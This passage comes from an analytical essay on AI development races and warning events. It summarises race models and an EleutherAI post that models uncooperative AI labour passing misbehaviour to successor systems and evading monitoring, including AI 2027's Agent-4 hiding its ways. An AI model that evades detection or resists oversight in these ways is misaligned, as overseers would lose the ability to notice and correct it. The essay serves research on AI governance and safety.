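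If firms can hide new models for some time before release, one can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, a safe pace lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. A pause that covers only releases would therefore do little to reassure a rival.

### When only the culprit pays

Earlier models of AI races left less room for an incident to change what teams do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In that model, any number of teams each choose a level of safety once, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Because the teams never choose again, nothing they learn during the race can change their behaviour.

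*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds, in which careful developers pay for precautions and careless ones move faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds on this model by adding a chance that people discover a developer has been careless and reject its products, so it earns nothing that round. This discovery is a simple kind of warning event, but it identifies the careless developer and penalizes only that developer.

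For example, a careless developer that works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival would get 60% of a round's benefit, since developers share it in proportion to their speed. Two careful developers would get 50% each. If we ignore the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, a developer gains from being careless in that round only if the chance of exposure is below about 17%. An incident that led customers and regulators to check developers more closely could raise the chance of exposure above that level and make developers more careful, even if nobody changed their mind about the risk of extinction.

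An experiment gives some support to the distinction between risks a developer bears itself and risks it shares with others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was high. But being behind made them more likely to choose unsafely, and some kept doing so even at considerable risk to themselves. Because the experiment was an idealised game, it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a real company.

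Together, these models suggest that two expectations affect a developer's response to a warning more than how bad the disaster looks: whether the developer will bear the harm alone, and whether its rivals will notice and follow if it stops.

### How misbehaviour might spread between generations of AI

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a post by David Johnston for the research group EleutherAI, focuses on how evidence accumulates, which the race models barely cover. It examines whether the AI systems that build the next generation of AI will mostly cooperate with human oversight.

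The model divides this AI labour into a cooperative part and an uncooperative part. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour and that tends to pass the same behaviour on to successor systems. In simplified notation, the uncooperative share, *q*, changes according to

*q*′ = *γ*(*U* − *q*),

where *U* is the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour and *γ* is how quickly new systems replace old ones. If the new systems are less cooperative than the existing ones, *q* rises.

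New uncooperative labour comes from mistakes by people who build AI, mistakes by cooperative AI systems, and uncooperative systems reproducing themselves. EleutherAI assumes that about 6% of the work of people and of cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI, which it calls leakage. It also assumes that uncooperative AI reproduces as effectively as cooperative AI. Developers currently catch and fix about 28% of the uncooperative labour from all three sources.

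EleutherAI estimates that people now do about five times as much of this work as AI does, and that 5% of the AI labour is uncooperative. With these figures, the equations give a *U* of about 5%, so the uncooperative share holds steady. If human work becomes negligible and nothing else changes, *U* rises to about 8% and the share begins to climb. The share would settle at about 16% if developers kept fixing the same fraction of problems.

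EleutherAI's central estimate is higher, at about 25%, because the fraction of problems that developers fix also changes. People and cooperative AI build monitoring methods, while AI systems become more complicated and harder to monitor, and uncooperative AI works on evading detection. Developers must observe a problem before they can fix it, so faster repairs alone have limited value.

The group treats a share above 10% as high-risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Roughly tripling monitoring, or increasing the repair rate about sixfold, would keep the central estimate below 10%. In 35% of simulated futures that vary the uncertain assumptions, the share stays below 10%.

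The inputs are much less certain than the equations make them look. EleutherAI assumes that all observed misbehaviour can pass itself on. It says this is untrue today but may become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

### What the model implies about warnings

A simple rule gives some warning in these simulations. It compares the misbehaviour developers observe with today's level, first when AI does as much of the work as people do and again when it does five times as much as people.

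| When developers check | Chance of staying below 10% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today | Chance if it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI does as much work as people | 60% | 29% |
| AI does five times as much | 79% | 22% |

Waiting makes the signal clearer but leaves less time to act on it. Reassuring evidence is also less reliable than evidence of danger. For every good future in the simulations, there is a bad one whose rate of observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's, so a clean record never proves that development is safe. This agrees with the earlier calculation about dangerous systems that pass their tests.

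These equations do not depend on takeoff speed. Uncooperative labour, monitoring and evasion all grow with total AI labour, so a faster takeoff passes through the same stages in less time. In EleutherAI's central case, where AI labour doubles every five months, the uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI does as much of the work as people. If AI labour doubled every month, this would take a little over three months. A two-month reaction would take up about 12% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second.

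As EleutherAI notes in an appendix, takeoff speed matters again once the model includes anything that runs on calendar time. Congressional hearings, treaty talks and human investigations all do, but the model leaves them out and holds policy fixed. It also treats the whole industry as one pool of labour, so it can't show how rivalry affects a company's decision to stop. It is most useful for estimating whether evidence will appear, which is the first step of the chain.

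It gives AI 2027 some support on that step. Agent-4 is far less cooperative than Agent-3, and EleutherAI represents this as a sudden jump in leakage to 90%. Such a jump produces a visible bump in observed misbehaviour, because a new uncooperative system needs time to develop ways of hiding. If the same amount of misbehaviour builds up gradually, there may be no bump, and so no obvious moment for a committee to meet.

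The model's results for what happens next are less encouraging. With leakage at 90%, developers would need to monitor and repair about 30 times as effectively to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. EleutherAI estimates that the slowdown ending cuts the pace of AI progress to about a tenth and raises safety investment about tenfold. Together, these changes could give roughly a 30-fold improvement if ten times the investment produced about three times the results. EleutherAI warns that these figures stretch what AI 2027's prose can support, and that a leakage rate of 80% or 99% would give a very different answer. The figures also cover only the effort needed to keep the uncooperative share down until researchers find a better way to align the AI.
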